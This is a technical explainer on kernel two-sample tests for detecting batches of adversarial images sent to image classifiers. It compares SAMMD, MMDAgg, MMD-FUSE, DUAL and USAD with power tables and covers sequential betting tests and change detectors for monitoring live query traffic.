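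In an ablation, which changes one component at a time, Gao and colleagues found that the features were the main reason for this success. They gave the tuned pixel kernel and the MMD-D kernel the same wild bootstrap as SAMMD, and SAMMD still performed better. All three kernels were tuned for power, so the remaining difference is what they compare. The comparison with MMD-D is somewhat unequal, though, because MMD-D had to learn its features from the 1,000 tuning images, whereas SAMMD's came from a classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs. A defender would have the same advantage in practice, because the classifier already exists.

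Gao and colleagues also tried features from a network other than the one under attack. They made PGD images against ResNet-18 and took the features from ResNet-34, then did the reverse. SAMMD still worked well in both directions, which they attribute to transferability. A customer who receives only labels from a provider might therefore run the test with their own network. The evidence is narrow, because the two networks share a design and a training set, and attacks transfer most easily between similar networks.

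Not every kind of feature gave a valid test. The two variants that flagged far too many clean batches took their features from single-input detectors:

- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the data vary in around it.
- The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of a class, scaled by how much the features normally vary in each direction.

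LID may have caused problems because a detector usually computes it from the other inputs in the same small group. If each group comes from one set, an image's score depends partly on which set it belongs to, and the scores within a set depend on one another. A threshold calculated as if the scores were independent is then wrong. SAMMD's features avoid this problem because each image's features depend only on that image and a network with fixed weights. Gao and colleagues left both variants out of the power comparisons.

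### Testing without a split

Only the choice of ε₀, σ_φ and σ_q requires splitting the batch. The classifier's features don't, because training ended before the queries arrived. Several later methods choose or combine kernels using the whole batch instead of splitting it.

Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (*Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, 2020) made an early attempt to tune and test on the same data, correcting the threshold for the dependence this creates. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (*MMD-FUSE*, 2023) report that the resulting test has low power in practice.

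Biggs and colleagues point out a simpler way to reuse the data. The tester may use the pooled inputs to choose a kernel, as long as the choice doesn't depend on which set each input came from. Reshuffling leaves the pool unchanged, so the real split and every reshuffled one use the same kernel, and the permutation test remains valid. This justifies the median heuristic and permits much more ambitious choices, such as training a network on the unlabelled pool to extract features.

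Such a choice can't be tailored to the difference between the sets, so the tester tries several kernels at once. Running ten separate tests at 0.5% each would keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%, but this is too strict when the kernels give similar results. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) introduced MMDAgg, which raises an alarm if any of its single-kernel tests does. It uses a second round of resampling to make each test as lenient as possible while keeping the overall rate at α.

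MMD-FUSE merges the kernels into one statistic. For *c* kernels it computes

$$\frac1\lambda\log\!\left(\frac1c\sum_{k=1}^{c}\exp\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_k}{\sqrt{N_k}}\right)\right)$$

where N_k is proportional to the average squared kernel value over the pool, and puts kernels of different scales on a common footing. This is a soft maximum: it never exceeds the largest of the scaled values, and falls short of it by at most log(c)/λ. Biggs and colleagues set λ to about *n*, so with ten kernels and 500 inputs the shortfall is at most 0.005. Unlike an ordinary maximum, it also rises when several kernels find a difference. Each reshuffle repeats the same calculation, so the threshold already allows for the number of kernels.

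In their experiment with CIFAR-10.1, a collection of new photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10, the tests that split the data used 1,000 images from each collection for tuning, leaving only 1,021 from each for testing. The other tests used all 2,021 for testing.

| Test | Split | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMD-FUSE | No | 93.7% |
| MMDAgg | No | 88.3% |
| Deep kernel (MMD-D) | Yes | 74.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | No | 67.8% |
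| Gaussian kernel, tuned bandwidth | Yes | 31.6% |

An untuned Gaussian kernel tested on all the data had more than twice the power of a tuned one tested on half. But the deep kernel had more power than the untuned Gaussian even though its data had to be split, so learning a good representation can be worth setting aside data for training. When Biggs and colleagues compared large sets of galaxy photographs, the deep kernel also outperformed MMD-FUSE.

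### Combining kernels that differ

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, accept the split and use the training half to learn several kernels that complement one another. In one of their examples, pairing the best kernel with a close copy gave less power than pairing it with a weaker kernel that captured something different. A kernel with very little power of its own was the least useful addition, however different it was.

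DUAL collects the estimated squared MMDs for all the kernels in a vector *U* and computes

$$T=n^2\,U^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}U$$

where Σ is the scaled covariance of the estimates for clean data. Suppose two kernels both give estimates two standard deviations above zero. If the estimates are uncorrelated, T = 4 + 4 = 8. If their correlation is 0.9, T = 8/1.9 = 4.2, barely more than the 4 that one kernel would give alone. Learning kernels that maximise *T* therefore favours ones that are both strong and different.

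DUAL then makes a further selection in the test half. It applies a transformation to remove the correlations, then keeps only the components whose signs match in both halves. In a clean batch, the signs match about half the time by chance. When there is a real difference, the signs of the informative components match more reliably as the samples grow. Every round of the bootstrap repeats the selection, so the threshold accounts for it and falls to about half of what it would be without selection.

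The variety of kernels matters more than their number. According to *DUAL*, MMDAgg gained no power when its designers used 100 or 1,000 kernels instead of 10.

### Comparisons on adversarial images in 2026

MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE are still standard baselines for general two-sample tests, and *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) uses both. In *USAD*, Zhou and colleagues compared them with SAMMD and DUAL on adversarial images. To make the images, they used PGD to attack a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that of the main SAMMD comparison. The table gives each test's power on batches of 50 for three fractions of adversarial images.

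| Test | 100% adversarial | 60% adversarial | 20% adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMMD | 83% | 34% | 5% |
| MMD-FUSE | 91% | 33% | 5% |
| DUAL | 100% | 81% | 7% |
| MMDAgg | 100% | 99% | 10% |

The ranking of MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE is uncertain. In a separate experiment on batch size that appears to use the same settings, MMDAgg has 91% power at 50 images and MMD-FUSE has 100%, the reverse of the figures above. The labels may be swapped in one of the two results. SAMMD and DUAL also use some queries for tuning, so their figures are comparable with the others only if the batch of 50 includes those queries.

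Even so, SAMMD is no longer the strongest MMD test for this task. DUAL clearly beat it in both experiments, and the gap was wider with ten images. When only a fifth of the images were adversarial, all four tests missed at least 90% of batches, and SAMMD flagged no more than 5%, the false-alarm limit for clean batches. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this weakness to the MMD itself, and their detector applies different statistics to features from the same layer.

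## Measuring spread and local instability

In *USAD*, Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD tests need large batches because the MMD compares average positions in feature space. Adversarial inputs often also differ from clean ones in how widely their features scatter and how much random noise changes those features. The researchers built a statistic for each difference and combined the two.

### What the MMD overlooks

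Their first piece of evidence is a plot of MMD from clean data against feature variance for many batches. The adversarial batches had much higher variance than the clean ones, with a clear gap between the groups, but their MMD values overlapped heavily. The power of the MMD test also fell quickly as batches got smaller, from 91% at 100 images to 78% at 50 and 59% at 20.

Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized kernel two-sample tests*, had found the same weakness in data unrelated to attacks. They drew 50 points from each of two 50-dimensional normal distributions and ran an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel at α = 0.05. When only the means differed, the test had 91% power. When the means were equal but one distribution had 10% more variance, its power was 7%. Adding a small difference in variance to the difference in means lowered the power to 89%, even though the distributions were further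 apart.

The squared MMD is the sum of two gaps: the average similarity within X minus the average similarity between X and Y, and the same for Y. A shift in the mean makes both gaps positive. But if Y is more spread out than X, points in Y are less similar to each other than to points in X, so the gap for Y is negative and nearly cancels the positive gap for X.

In a simplified version of this example, with independent coordinates and a bandwidth of 10, the squared MMD is about 0.0004. Its estimate varies between clean batches with a standard deviation of about 0.0024, so the noise hides the difference. The average similarities within the two sets differ by 0.029, and the estimate of that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.012. The same 100 points therefore contain a usable signal that the MMD mostly discards.

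With enough data, a Gaussian-kernel MMD would still detect the extra variance, because the kernel is characteristic. The weakness matters to a defender who has only a few queries.

### Variance discrepancy

The variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of the two sets directly. Let φ(x) be the classifier's features for input *x* and ℓ a kernel on those features. The spread of P is

$$V_P=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\phi(x),\phi(x))-\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\phi(x),\phi(x'))$$

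where *x* and *x′* are independent draws from P. This is the average squared distance between an input's bump and the mean embedding. With a Gaussian kernel the first term is 1, so the spread is one minus the average similarity of two different inputs. The statistic is

$$\mathrm{VD}(P,Q)=(V_P-V_Q)^2$$

For example, let X = {0, 1} and Y = {−1, 2}, with σ = 1. Both sets have an average of 0.5, but the points in Y are farther apart.

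- The two points in X have similarity 0.607, so the spread of X is 1 − 0.607 = 0.393.
- The two points in Y have similarity 0.011, so the spread of Y is 1 − 0.011 = 0.989.
- The estimated VD is (0.989 − 0.393)² ≈ 0.355.

The average similarity between the sets is 0.371, so the estimated squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.011 − 2 × 0.371 = −0.12, which is no evidence that the sets differ.

The statistic squares the difference, so it also rises when a batch's features are unusually tightly clustered. Zhou and colleagues expect attacks to change the spread in either direction.

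The idea has close predecessors. Song and Chen split their statistic into one part equivalent to the MMD and another based on the difference between the two within-set similarities. With a Gaussian kernel and sets of equal size, a permutation test on the second part gives exactly the same p-value as one on VD. *USAD* is new in applying this quantity to a classifier's features to detect attacks.

*Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy* (Makigusa, 2020) compares the full covariance of the embedded inputs, which measures how much they vary in every direction and how those variations are related. VD compares only the total variance. If one set varies mostly from left to right and the other varies just as much up and down, their covariances differ but their total variances can be identical.

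Even so, VD outperformed Makigusa's statistic when Zhou and colleagues tested both on the same CIFAR-10 images. VD had 96% power against FGSM and 60% against PGD, compared with 52% and 46% for Makigusa's statistic. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the two were nearly equal, at 45% and 43%. This may be because these attacks change the total spread, while the full comparison also picks up sampling noise from many directions that hardly change.

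### Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how an input's features respond to noise. The detector computes it as follows:

1. Make *K* copies of an input and add independent Gaussian noise to each. The experiments normally used K = 200 and a standard deviation of 1/255, or one brightness step.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the features, then reduce their number with principal component analysis.
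3. Compute the covariance matrix of the *K* sets of features, where φ̄ is their average:

$$\Sigma_x=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\phi(x+\delta_k)-\bar\phi\big)\big(\phi(x+\delta_k)-\bar\phi\big)^{\top}$$

4. Repeat this for every reference input and every query. Each input now has one matrix.
5. Compute the unbiased squared MMD between the reference matrices and the query matrices.

PCD is therefore an MMD, but it compares covariance matrices instead of the features themselves. One of the two kernels that Zhou and colleagues used for this is

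$$\rho(\Sigma,\Sigma')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\log\Sigma-\log\Sigma'\rVert^2}{b^2}\right)$$

where *b* is a bandwidth. The logarithm makes the kernel respond to ratios. With a single feature, a rise in variance from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2. The other kernel leaves out the logarithms.

For small noise, the features change almost linearly, and the covariance is roughly *s*²JJᵀ, where *s* is the standard deviation of the noise and J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input values. PCD thus compares how steeply the features change around each input. They plausibly change more steeply around adversarial inputs, because an attack limited to small changes has to find directions in which those changes have a large effect. The researchers also argue that adversarial inputs lie close to the boundaries between classes. Closeness to a boundary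 doesn't by itself guarantee steeper features, since the classifier's last step is linear, so the link between the two needs experimental support.

They first tested both statistics on a two-dimensional toy classifier. Moving the queries closer to the boundary, from 0.5 to 0.02 units away, raised PCD from 0 to 1.64 and left VD at about 0.003. Spreading the queries out at a fixed distance from the boundary raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at 0. The two statistics measure different things, but a toy classifier can't show how real attacks affect them.

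The researchers used four attacks on a ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The attacks that changed the spread most were the easiest for VD to detect. AutoAttack changed it by 0.046 and VD's power was 26%, while FGSM changed it by 0.140 and VD's power was 79%. This relationship nearly follows from the definition of VD, which is the square of the change in spread. The PCD results are more informative because distance to a decision boundary is measured separately from PCD. Attacks whose images lay closer to one tended to be easier for PCD to detect. FGSM's images were the closest, and PCD's power was highest against them, at 31%. Four attacks are too few to establish this relationship firmly.

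### Combining the two statistics

The full detector, USAD, combines the two statistics with the formula from *DUAL*:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}\widehat{\mathrm{VD}}&\widehat{\mathrm{PCD}}\end{pmatrix}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\widehat{\mathrm{VD}}\\ \widehat{\mathrm{PCD}}\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix Σ̂ describes how the two statistics vary together on clean data. The defender estimates it from a set of clean inputs separate from the reference set and the queries. The defender repeatedly draws two non-overlapping groups from this set and computes VD and PCD between them, then takes the covariance of the results. The matrix stays fixed while a permutation test sets the alarm threshold.

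As in *DUAL*, the matrix avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it also means that an increase in a second statistic can lower the combined score. In the earlier example, two estimates with a correlation of 0.9, both two standard deviations above zero, gave T = 4.2. If one is two standard deviations above zero and the other is zero, T = 4/(1 − 0.81) = 21, because that pattern is rarer in clean data.

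Zhou and colleagues prove that VD, PCD and USAD each keep the false-alarm rate at or below α for clean batches of any size. The proof is the usual one for permutation tests. It requires Σ̂ and anything else the defender fits in advance, such as the kernel bandwidths and the principal components, to be independent of the data under test. Fitting them on the reference set alone would treat the reference set and the batch differently.

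The theorems on power are weaker than the one for a characteristic kernel. With a bounded kernel, VD's power rises to 100% as both sets grow in proportion, provided that V_P and V_Q differ. This is because reshuffling gives both sets the same mixture of inputs, so their spreads converge and the threshold falls to zero, while the observed difference does not. PCD has the corresponding guarantee if the mean embeddings of the covariance matrices differ, and USAD has it if either condition holds. These results don't cover cases where P and Q differ but both quantities are the same, or give the power for a batch of ten.

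### Power with small batches

The main comparison used PGD with a budget of 4/255 against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the power at α = 0.05 for different batch sizes *m*. Every query was adversarial, so these figures don't apply to mixed batches.

| Test | m = 10 | m = 20 | m = 30 | m = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| MMDAgg | 34.2% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
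| MMD-FUSE | 52.4% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 100% |
| DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| PCD | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

VD accounts for the whole improvement here. PCD did worse than both DUAL and MMD-FUSE at ten images, so a test of local instability alone would not have improved on them. DUAL's 100% at 30 images shows that an MMD with well-chosen kernels can detect this attack, but it needs about three times as many queries.

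The comparison somewhat favours the new statistics. The researchers limited MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and DUAL, which normally use more kernels, to two each to match the two statistics in USAD. They also tested only images that had fooled the classifier. A real queue of inputs would also include an attacker's failed attempts, which may be harder to detect.

Smaller perturbations are much harder to detect. With a budget of 1/255 and batches of 50, USAD's power ranged from 22% against the basic iterative method to 81% against FGSM, and was 30% against AutoAttack. USAD still had higher power than SAMMD against every attack. At budgets of 4/255 and above, USAD detected at least 98% of batches for all five attacks.

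It is unclear how much PCD adds to VD on this classifier. Against PGD at 2/255, USAD had 92.5% power and VD had 68.7% in the main results, but they had 77.9% and 77.7% in a later experiment on how to combine PCD and VD. At 3/255, PCD alone had 92.4% power in the main results and 31.3% in the later experiment. Both experiments used five-step PGD on a ResNet-18 with batches of 50, so the results should have been much closer.

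### Other classifiers and attacks

The case for PCD is stronger on other networks. The next table shows power at a budget of 4/255 with 50 adversarial images. WRN-28 is a wide version of ResNet, and ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Classifier and attack | SAMMD | VD | PCD | USAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
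| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, PGD | 45% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, FGSM | 40% | 52% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT-B-16 on ImageNet, PGD | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B-16 on ImageNet, FGSM | 100% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| WRN-28 on CIFAR-10, PGD | 37% | 32% | 94% | 96% |
| WRN-28 on CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 36% | 48% | 91% | 95% |

On WRN-28, VD detected fewer PGD batches than SAMMD, and far fewer than DUAL, which had 88% power. Choosing VD for this network because of its perfect score on ResNet-18 would have been a serious mistake. USAD remained reliable because PCD detected most of the batches that VD missed.

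A larger perturbation doesn't always increase VD's power. Its power against FGSM on the vision transformer rose from 53% at 1/255 to 81% at 3/255, then fell to 64% at 8/255. This could happen if small perturbations change the spread in one direction and larger ones partly reverse the change.

The ImageNet results come from only 500 adversarial images per attack, from which the researchers repeatedly drew batches of 50. At a budget of 1/255, USAD detected every batch aimed at the vision transformer but only 14% to 75% of those aimed at ResNet-50, so detection depends on the classifier as well as the attack.

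In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues made adversarial images against two wide ResNets and a Swin transformer but took the features from a ResNet-18. PCD and USAD had 100% power for every network and attack, and VD had at least 99%. SAMMD's power ranged from 19% to 79%. Gao and colleagues had reported that SAMMD transferred well between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, but those networks are much more alike. SAMMD's power also varied between experiments. For PGD images made against ResNet-18 itself, it was 56% here and 83% in the main comparison.

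USAD also works for other ways of measuring the perturbation:

- **L2 attacks.** USAD and PCD detected almost every batch once the budget reached 64/255. Against AutoAttack and FGSM, USAD already did so at 48/255.
- **Attacks on a few pixels.** VD and USAD had 100% power in nearly every setting, including attacks limited to ten pixels.
- **L1 attacks**, which limit the sum of all the changes. At the smallest budget, VD still had 98% power but PCD had only 23%. PCD's power rose to 72% at three times that budget.

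The researchers also applied the method to videos from UCF101, a collection of short clips of human actions. They attacked 65 videos from two classes, archery and applying eye make-up, and treated 40 frames from each video as a batch. The detector flagged 81.5% of the attacked videos and raised no false alarms on clean pairs.

These results warrant more caution than those for photographs. Because frames from one video depend on each other, clean clips of different people should often cause false alarms, so a false-alarm rate of zero is surprising. That rate would make sense if the paired clips came from the same video, but a provider who receives an altered video doesn't usually have the original to compare it with.

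### Computing cost

VD needs only the features the classifier already computes. With 50 reference images and 50 queries, a VD test took 0.016 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 on ImageNet, compared with 0.024 and 0.097 for SAMMD. USAD took 0.132 and 0.772 seconds, nearly all of it for PCD.

The times for USAD probably leave out most of the work of running the classifier on noisy copies. With K = 200, a test on 100 images requires 20,000 runs. Zhou and colleagues timed the whole process for PCD on 110 CIFAR-10 images at 0.643 seconds. Using 100 copies instead of 200 cut this to 0.374 seconds and left the power at 50%, but 50 copies lowered the power to 35%.

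A defender can compute the covariances of the reference images in advance, but each new query still needs at least 100 extra runs of the classifier, so a provider who tests all incoming traffic would need at least 100 times as much computing for classification. The researchers suggest using VD when speed is critical and USAD when reliability matters more. The WRN-28 results show how much detection performance can be lost by choosing VD over USAD.

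### Shifts that leave the spread unchanged

VD can't detect a shift in the average if the spread stays the same. The earlier sets {0, 1} and {2, 3} both have a spread of 0.393, so VD is exactly zero, even though their squared MMD was 0.77.

The same would happen if an attack moved the features of every image by the same amount in the same direction. PCD would also miss this attack if the features reacted to noise as before. The attacks in these experiments don't behave this way, but an attacker who knows the statistics has a reason to design one that does.

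The obvious remedy is to add the MMD to the combination, which the formula for *T* allows. Zhou and colleagues tried this against PGD on CIFAR-10 with batches of 50.

| Statistics combined | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VD and PCD | 76.9% | 77.5% | 100% |
| VD, PCD and MMD | 61.1% | 69.7% | 100% |

Adding the MMD lowered the power against small perturbations because it added more noise than signal. Some loss is unavoidable when a new statistic contributes nothing. If the statistics were independent and normally distributed, adding such a statistic to the other two would raise the alarm threshold for *T* from 5.99 to 7.81 and reduce a power of 77% to about 71%. The actual loss was close to this at 2/255 but larger at 1/255. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with kernels in *DUAL*, where some random selections of five kernels gave more power than all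 20 together.

To cover the blind spot, a defender could instead run USAD at α = 0.04 and a separate MMD test at α = 0.01. The overall false-alarm rate would still be at most 5%, and USAD would lose only a little power, but the MMD test would detect only fairly large shifts.

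## Running the test on live traffic

The provider tests live queries in windows, either separate ones filled from a queue or a sliding one of the latest *m* queries. The provider doesn't control how many queries in a window are adversarial, and the share may be tiny.

### The limit set by dilution

Suppose each query is adversarial with probability π, independently of the others. A window of *m* queries then contains no adversarial input with probability (1 − π)^m. Such a window is an ordinary clean batch, so the test flags it with probability at most α. Even if the test flagged every other window, its power against this traffic would satisfy

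$$\text{power}\;\le\;\alpha(1-\pi)^m+1-(1-\pi)^m\;\le\;\alpha+\big[1-(1-\pi)^m\big]$$

If each query independently has probability π = 0.001 of being adversarial, a window of *m* = 50 queries has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one adversarial input. At α = 0.05, no test can then have more than about 10% power. Reaching 80% power would take at least 1,558 queries per window.

A test on live traffic needs many more queries when only a small fraction are adversarial, because those few barely change an average over the whole window. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is proportional to π², where π is the adversarial fraction. If π falls fivefold, the defender therefore needs about 25 times as many queries and 25 times as many reference inputs to get the same power.

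Zhou and colleagues measured the effect with batches of 50, using PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255 to attack a ResNet-18. The last column is the false-alarm rate.

| Adversarial fraction | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 77.8% | 6.0% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% | 3.8% |
| PCD | 99.6% | 95.2% | 35.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
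| SAMMD | 82.8% | 62.0% | 34.4% | 19.6% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

Each batch in the 20% column contains ten adversarial images and 40 clean ones. USAD detected only 35% of these batches, but it detected every batch that contained ten adversarial images and no clean ones.

VD had much higher power here than the combined test, USAD (78% against 35%). A normal approximation suggests that if PCD had contributed only noise, combining the two would have lowered VD's power to about 68%, so the larger drop needs another explanation. The listed settings give USAD a kernel bandwidth more than three times as wide as VD's, so the two tests may not have measured quite the same spread. But VD isn't generally a safe choice for diluted attacks, because on WRN-28 it missed most PGD batches even without dilution.

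Mixing also changes what VD measures. If V_A is the spread of the adversarial inputs, the spread of the whole batch's distribution is

$$V_Q=(1-\pi)V_P+\pi V_A+\pi(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A)$$

The last term appears because two groups in different places are more spread out together than either is alone. VD can't detect an attack that moves all the features equally when the batch is fully adversarial, but it can when half the batch is clean. Mixing in clean inputs can also hide an attack from VD. If the adversarial inputs are more tightly clustered than the clean ones, the decrease in spread from the clustering can cancel the increase from the distance between the groups at a particular fraction of adversarial inputs.

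### Larger windows

Zhou and colleagues also tried lower fractions and larger batches, with a stronger attack (8/255) and a reference set fixed at 100 images. The table gives USAD's power.

| Adversarial fraction | m = 50 | m = 100 | m = 200 | m = 500 | m = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65.0% | 83.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

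The MMD tests did worse. At a 10% fraction, DUAL reached 58% power with 1,000 queries, while SAMMD, MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE stayed near the false-alarm rate at every sample size.

The gains level off because the reference set doesn't grow. According to the researchers' approximate theory, power depends mainly on Nπ², where N = nm/(n + m) is the effective sample size. With 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 queries raises N only from 33 to 91, and N cannot exceed 100. The results fit this pattern well. With π = 10% and 50 queries, Nπ² is 0.33 and the power is 65%; with π = 5% and 1,000 queries, Nπ² is 0.23 and the power is 40%.

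Enlarging the reference set may therefore help more than waiting for more queries. If the pattern holds, 1,000 reference images and only 154 queries should give 65% power when 5% of queries are adversarial, which no number of queries would achieve with 100 reference images. When only 0.1% are adversarial, the same calculation suggests that the test would need about 333,000 queries, even with an unlimited reference set, and the attacker would by then have received answers to about 333 adversarial inputs.

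### A thousand tests a day

A provider that receives 50,000 queries a day and tests them in separate windows of 50 will run 1,000 tests a day. If all the traffic is clean, α = 0.05 gives an average of 50 false alarms a day. If an attacker fills ten of the windows and the test has 80% power, about eight of the day's 58 alarms are real. Testing a sliding window after every query would raise the average for clean traffic to 2,500 false alarms. These would cluster, because neighbouring windows share 49 of their 50 queries.

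Using one reference set all day creates another problem, because the permutation test's false-alarm guarantee is an average over possible reference sets, and a particular set may be unusual. For example, in a simple two-sided test for a difference in averages, with 100 reference inputs and windows of 50, about one defender in twenty will have a reference average at least two standard errors from the true value. If it is off by exactly two standard errors, the false-alarm rate is 16%, or 160 false alarms a day until somebody replaces the set. With 10,000 reference inputs, an error of two standard errors gives a rate of only 5.2%.

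The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to use a stricter α, but this also makes the test more likely to miss a real difference. The bakery test illustrates this, again with every loaf 10 g light.

| α | False alarms per 1,000 clean tests | Power with 25 loaves | Loaves needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 50 | 80% | 25 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 28% | 62 |
| 0.00005 | 0.05 | 8% | 90 |

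The threshold in the last row keeps the probability of any false alarm during the day below 5%. It severely reduces power at a fixed batch size, but a batch 3.6 times as large restores that power. This is a much smaller increase than the 25-fold one needed to offset a fivefold dilution. The permutation test would also need at least 19,999 reshuffles per window to produce a p-value small enough to meet the threshold.

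### Testing by betting

With fixed windows, the defender must choose *m* without knowing how strong the attack will be. Retesting a growing batch after every query doesn't solve this, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and with an ordinary threshold a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain.

Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, give a test that stays valid under continuous monitoring. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two distributions differ. Each round *t* has four steps:

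1. Use the earlier rounds to choose a function g_t, with values between −½ and ½, and a stake λ_t.
2. Take one new reference input x_t and one new query y_t.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ_t(g_t(x_t) − g_t(y_t)).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α.

In the MMD version, g_t is a running estimate of the witness function, which best separates the two distributions. The stake never exceeds one half in either direction, so the bettor can't go bankrupt.

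If P = Q, g_t(x_t) and g_t(y_t) have the same average, so the bet is fair whatever function the bettor chose. By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts with 1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has a probability of at most α of *ever* reaching 1/α. At α = 0.05, the defender raises the alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches 20. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 5% over the entire stream, however often the defender checks the wealth.

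Betting removes the need to choose *m* in advance, but dilution still slows detection. Suppose the bettor can make even-money bets and wins 60% of them. With the ideal stake, wealth grows by about 2% a round and reaches 20 after roughly 150 rounds. A classifier two-sample test with 60% accuracy needs about the same number of held-out inputs for 80% power. If dilution cuts the advantage to a fifth, so that the bettor wins only 52% of the time, reaching 20 takes about 3,700 rounds. Shekhar and Ramdas prove a matching general result, that the expected number of rounds grows roughly as one over the squared MMD. They also show that in some cases no sequential test with the same guarantees can do much better.

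In their experiments on ten-dimensional normal data, the test stopped sooner when the difference was larger, without any advance information about its size. They didn't try it on adversarial inputs, and live traffic would raise two practical difficulties:

- **Fresh reference inputs.** The bet is fair only if g_t doesn't depend on x_t, so the defender can't simply recycle a reference set that has already shaped g_t. At 50,000 queries a day, one-to-one pairing uses 50,000 new clean inputs a day. The method allows a round to compare one reference input with the average of many queries, but the noise from that single input then limits the evidence.
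- **Computing time.** The test needs no reshuffling, but each round of the kernel version compares the new inputs with all earlier ones. A month of clean traffic would require over a trillion kernel evaluations unless the defender restarted the test or shortened its memory.

Pairing allows P and Q to change over time, as long as they are equal to each other in every round. A defender who pairs each query with a trusted input collected the same day can therefore avoid false alarms from seasonal changes. Shekhar and Ramdas state the null hypothesis more loosely, in terms of long-run average differences, but the fairness argument requires equality in each round. Otherwise, a brief early difference could make the bettor rich even if it later disappeared.

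### Attacks that begin later

The betting test suits an attack that is present from the start, because after weeks of clean traffic the bettor may have lost most of the initial wealth. If only 0.01 remains, it has to grow 2,000-fold before the alarm goes off.

*E-detectors* (2022) provides a framework for detecting changes that begin at an unknown time. One such detector acts as if a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joined in every round. If L_t is the betting factor in round *t*, their total wealth is

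$$R_t=(R_{t-1}+1)\,L_t,\qquad R_0=0$$

and the alarm goes off when R_t reaches a threshold *A*. A late attack no longer has to make up for old losses, because recent bettors haven't had time to lose much.

On clean traffic the average total grows by 1 each round, so R_t − t is a martingale. The total is at least *A* when an alarm occurs, so the average wait for a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least *A* rounds. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) warns that controlling only this average still permits many early false alarms. A rule that raised an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waited two million rounds would have an average run length of one million.

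The detector above avoids this. For detectors built from this kind of sum, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that the probability of a false alarm in the first *r* rounds is at most *r*/*A*. If *A* is one million and the classifier receives 50,000 queries a day, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 days, and the probability of one on the first day is at most 5%.

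The same paper gives a stricter version, which limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. New bettors start with smaller and smaller amounts that add up to no more than 1, so a late attack takes longer to detect. With the bettor who wins 60% of the time, the detector with *A* at one million needs about 690 rounds after the attack begins, while the stricter version at α = 0.05 needs about 1,560 for an attack that begins after a month, if the bettor joining in round *s* starts with 1/(s(s + 1)). For a provider that can investigate an occasional false alarm, the first guarantee seems the better choice.

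A provider can also reduce dilution by testing each account or source as a separate stream. If one account sends 20 of 1,000 queries and ten of those 20 are adversarial, adversarial inputs make up 1% of all traffic but half of that account's queries. Separate streams again require many tests at once. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) applies a multiple-testing rule to the detectors' values at each time and controls false discoveries across the streams. Separate streams help much less if the attacker can spread the inputs over many accounts.

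### Harmless changes

An alarm means only that the queries differ from the reference set. Adversarial inputs can cause that, but so can a new camera or a change in what people photograph. Sequential tests don't prevent alarms from these other changes, because they control false alarms only when the two distributions are equal.

Changes in class proportions are a particular problem for tests on features, because features cluster by class. Suppose ten equally common classes form separate, equally tight clusters. If trucks rise from 10% to 20% of the traffic and the other classes shrink evenly, the squared MMD is about 0.011 times the average similarity within a class. If an attack instead gave a random 10% of the images the features of typical trucks, the squared MMD would be only 0.009 times that similarity, so the ordinary increase in trucks would look more suspicious than the attack.

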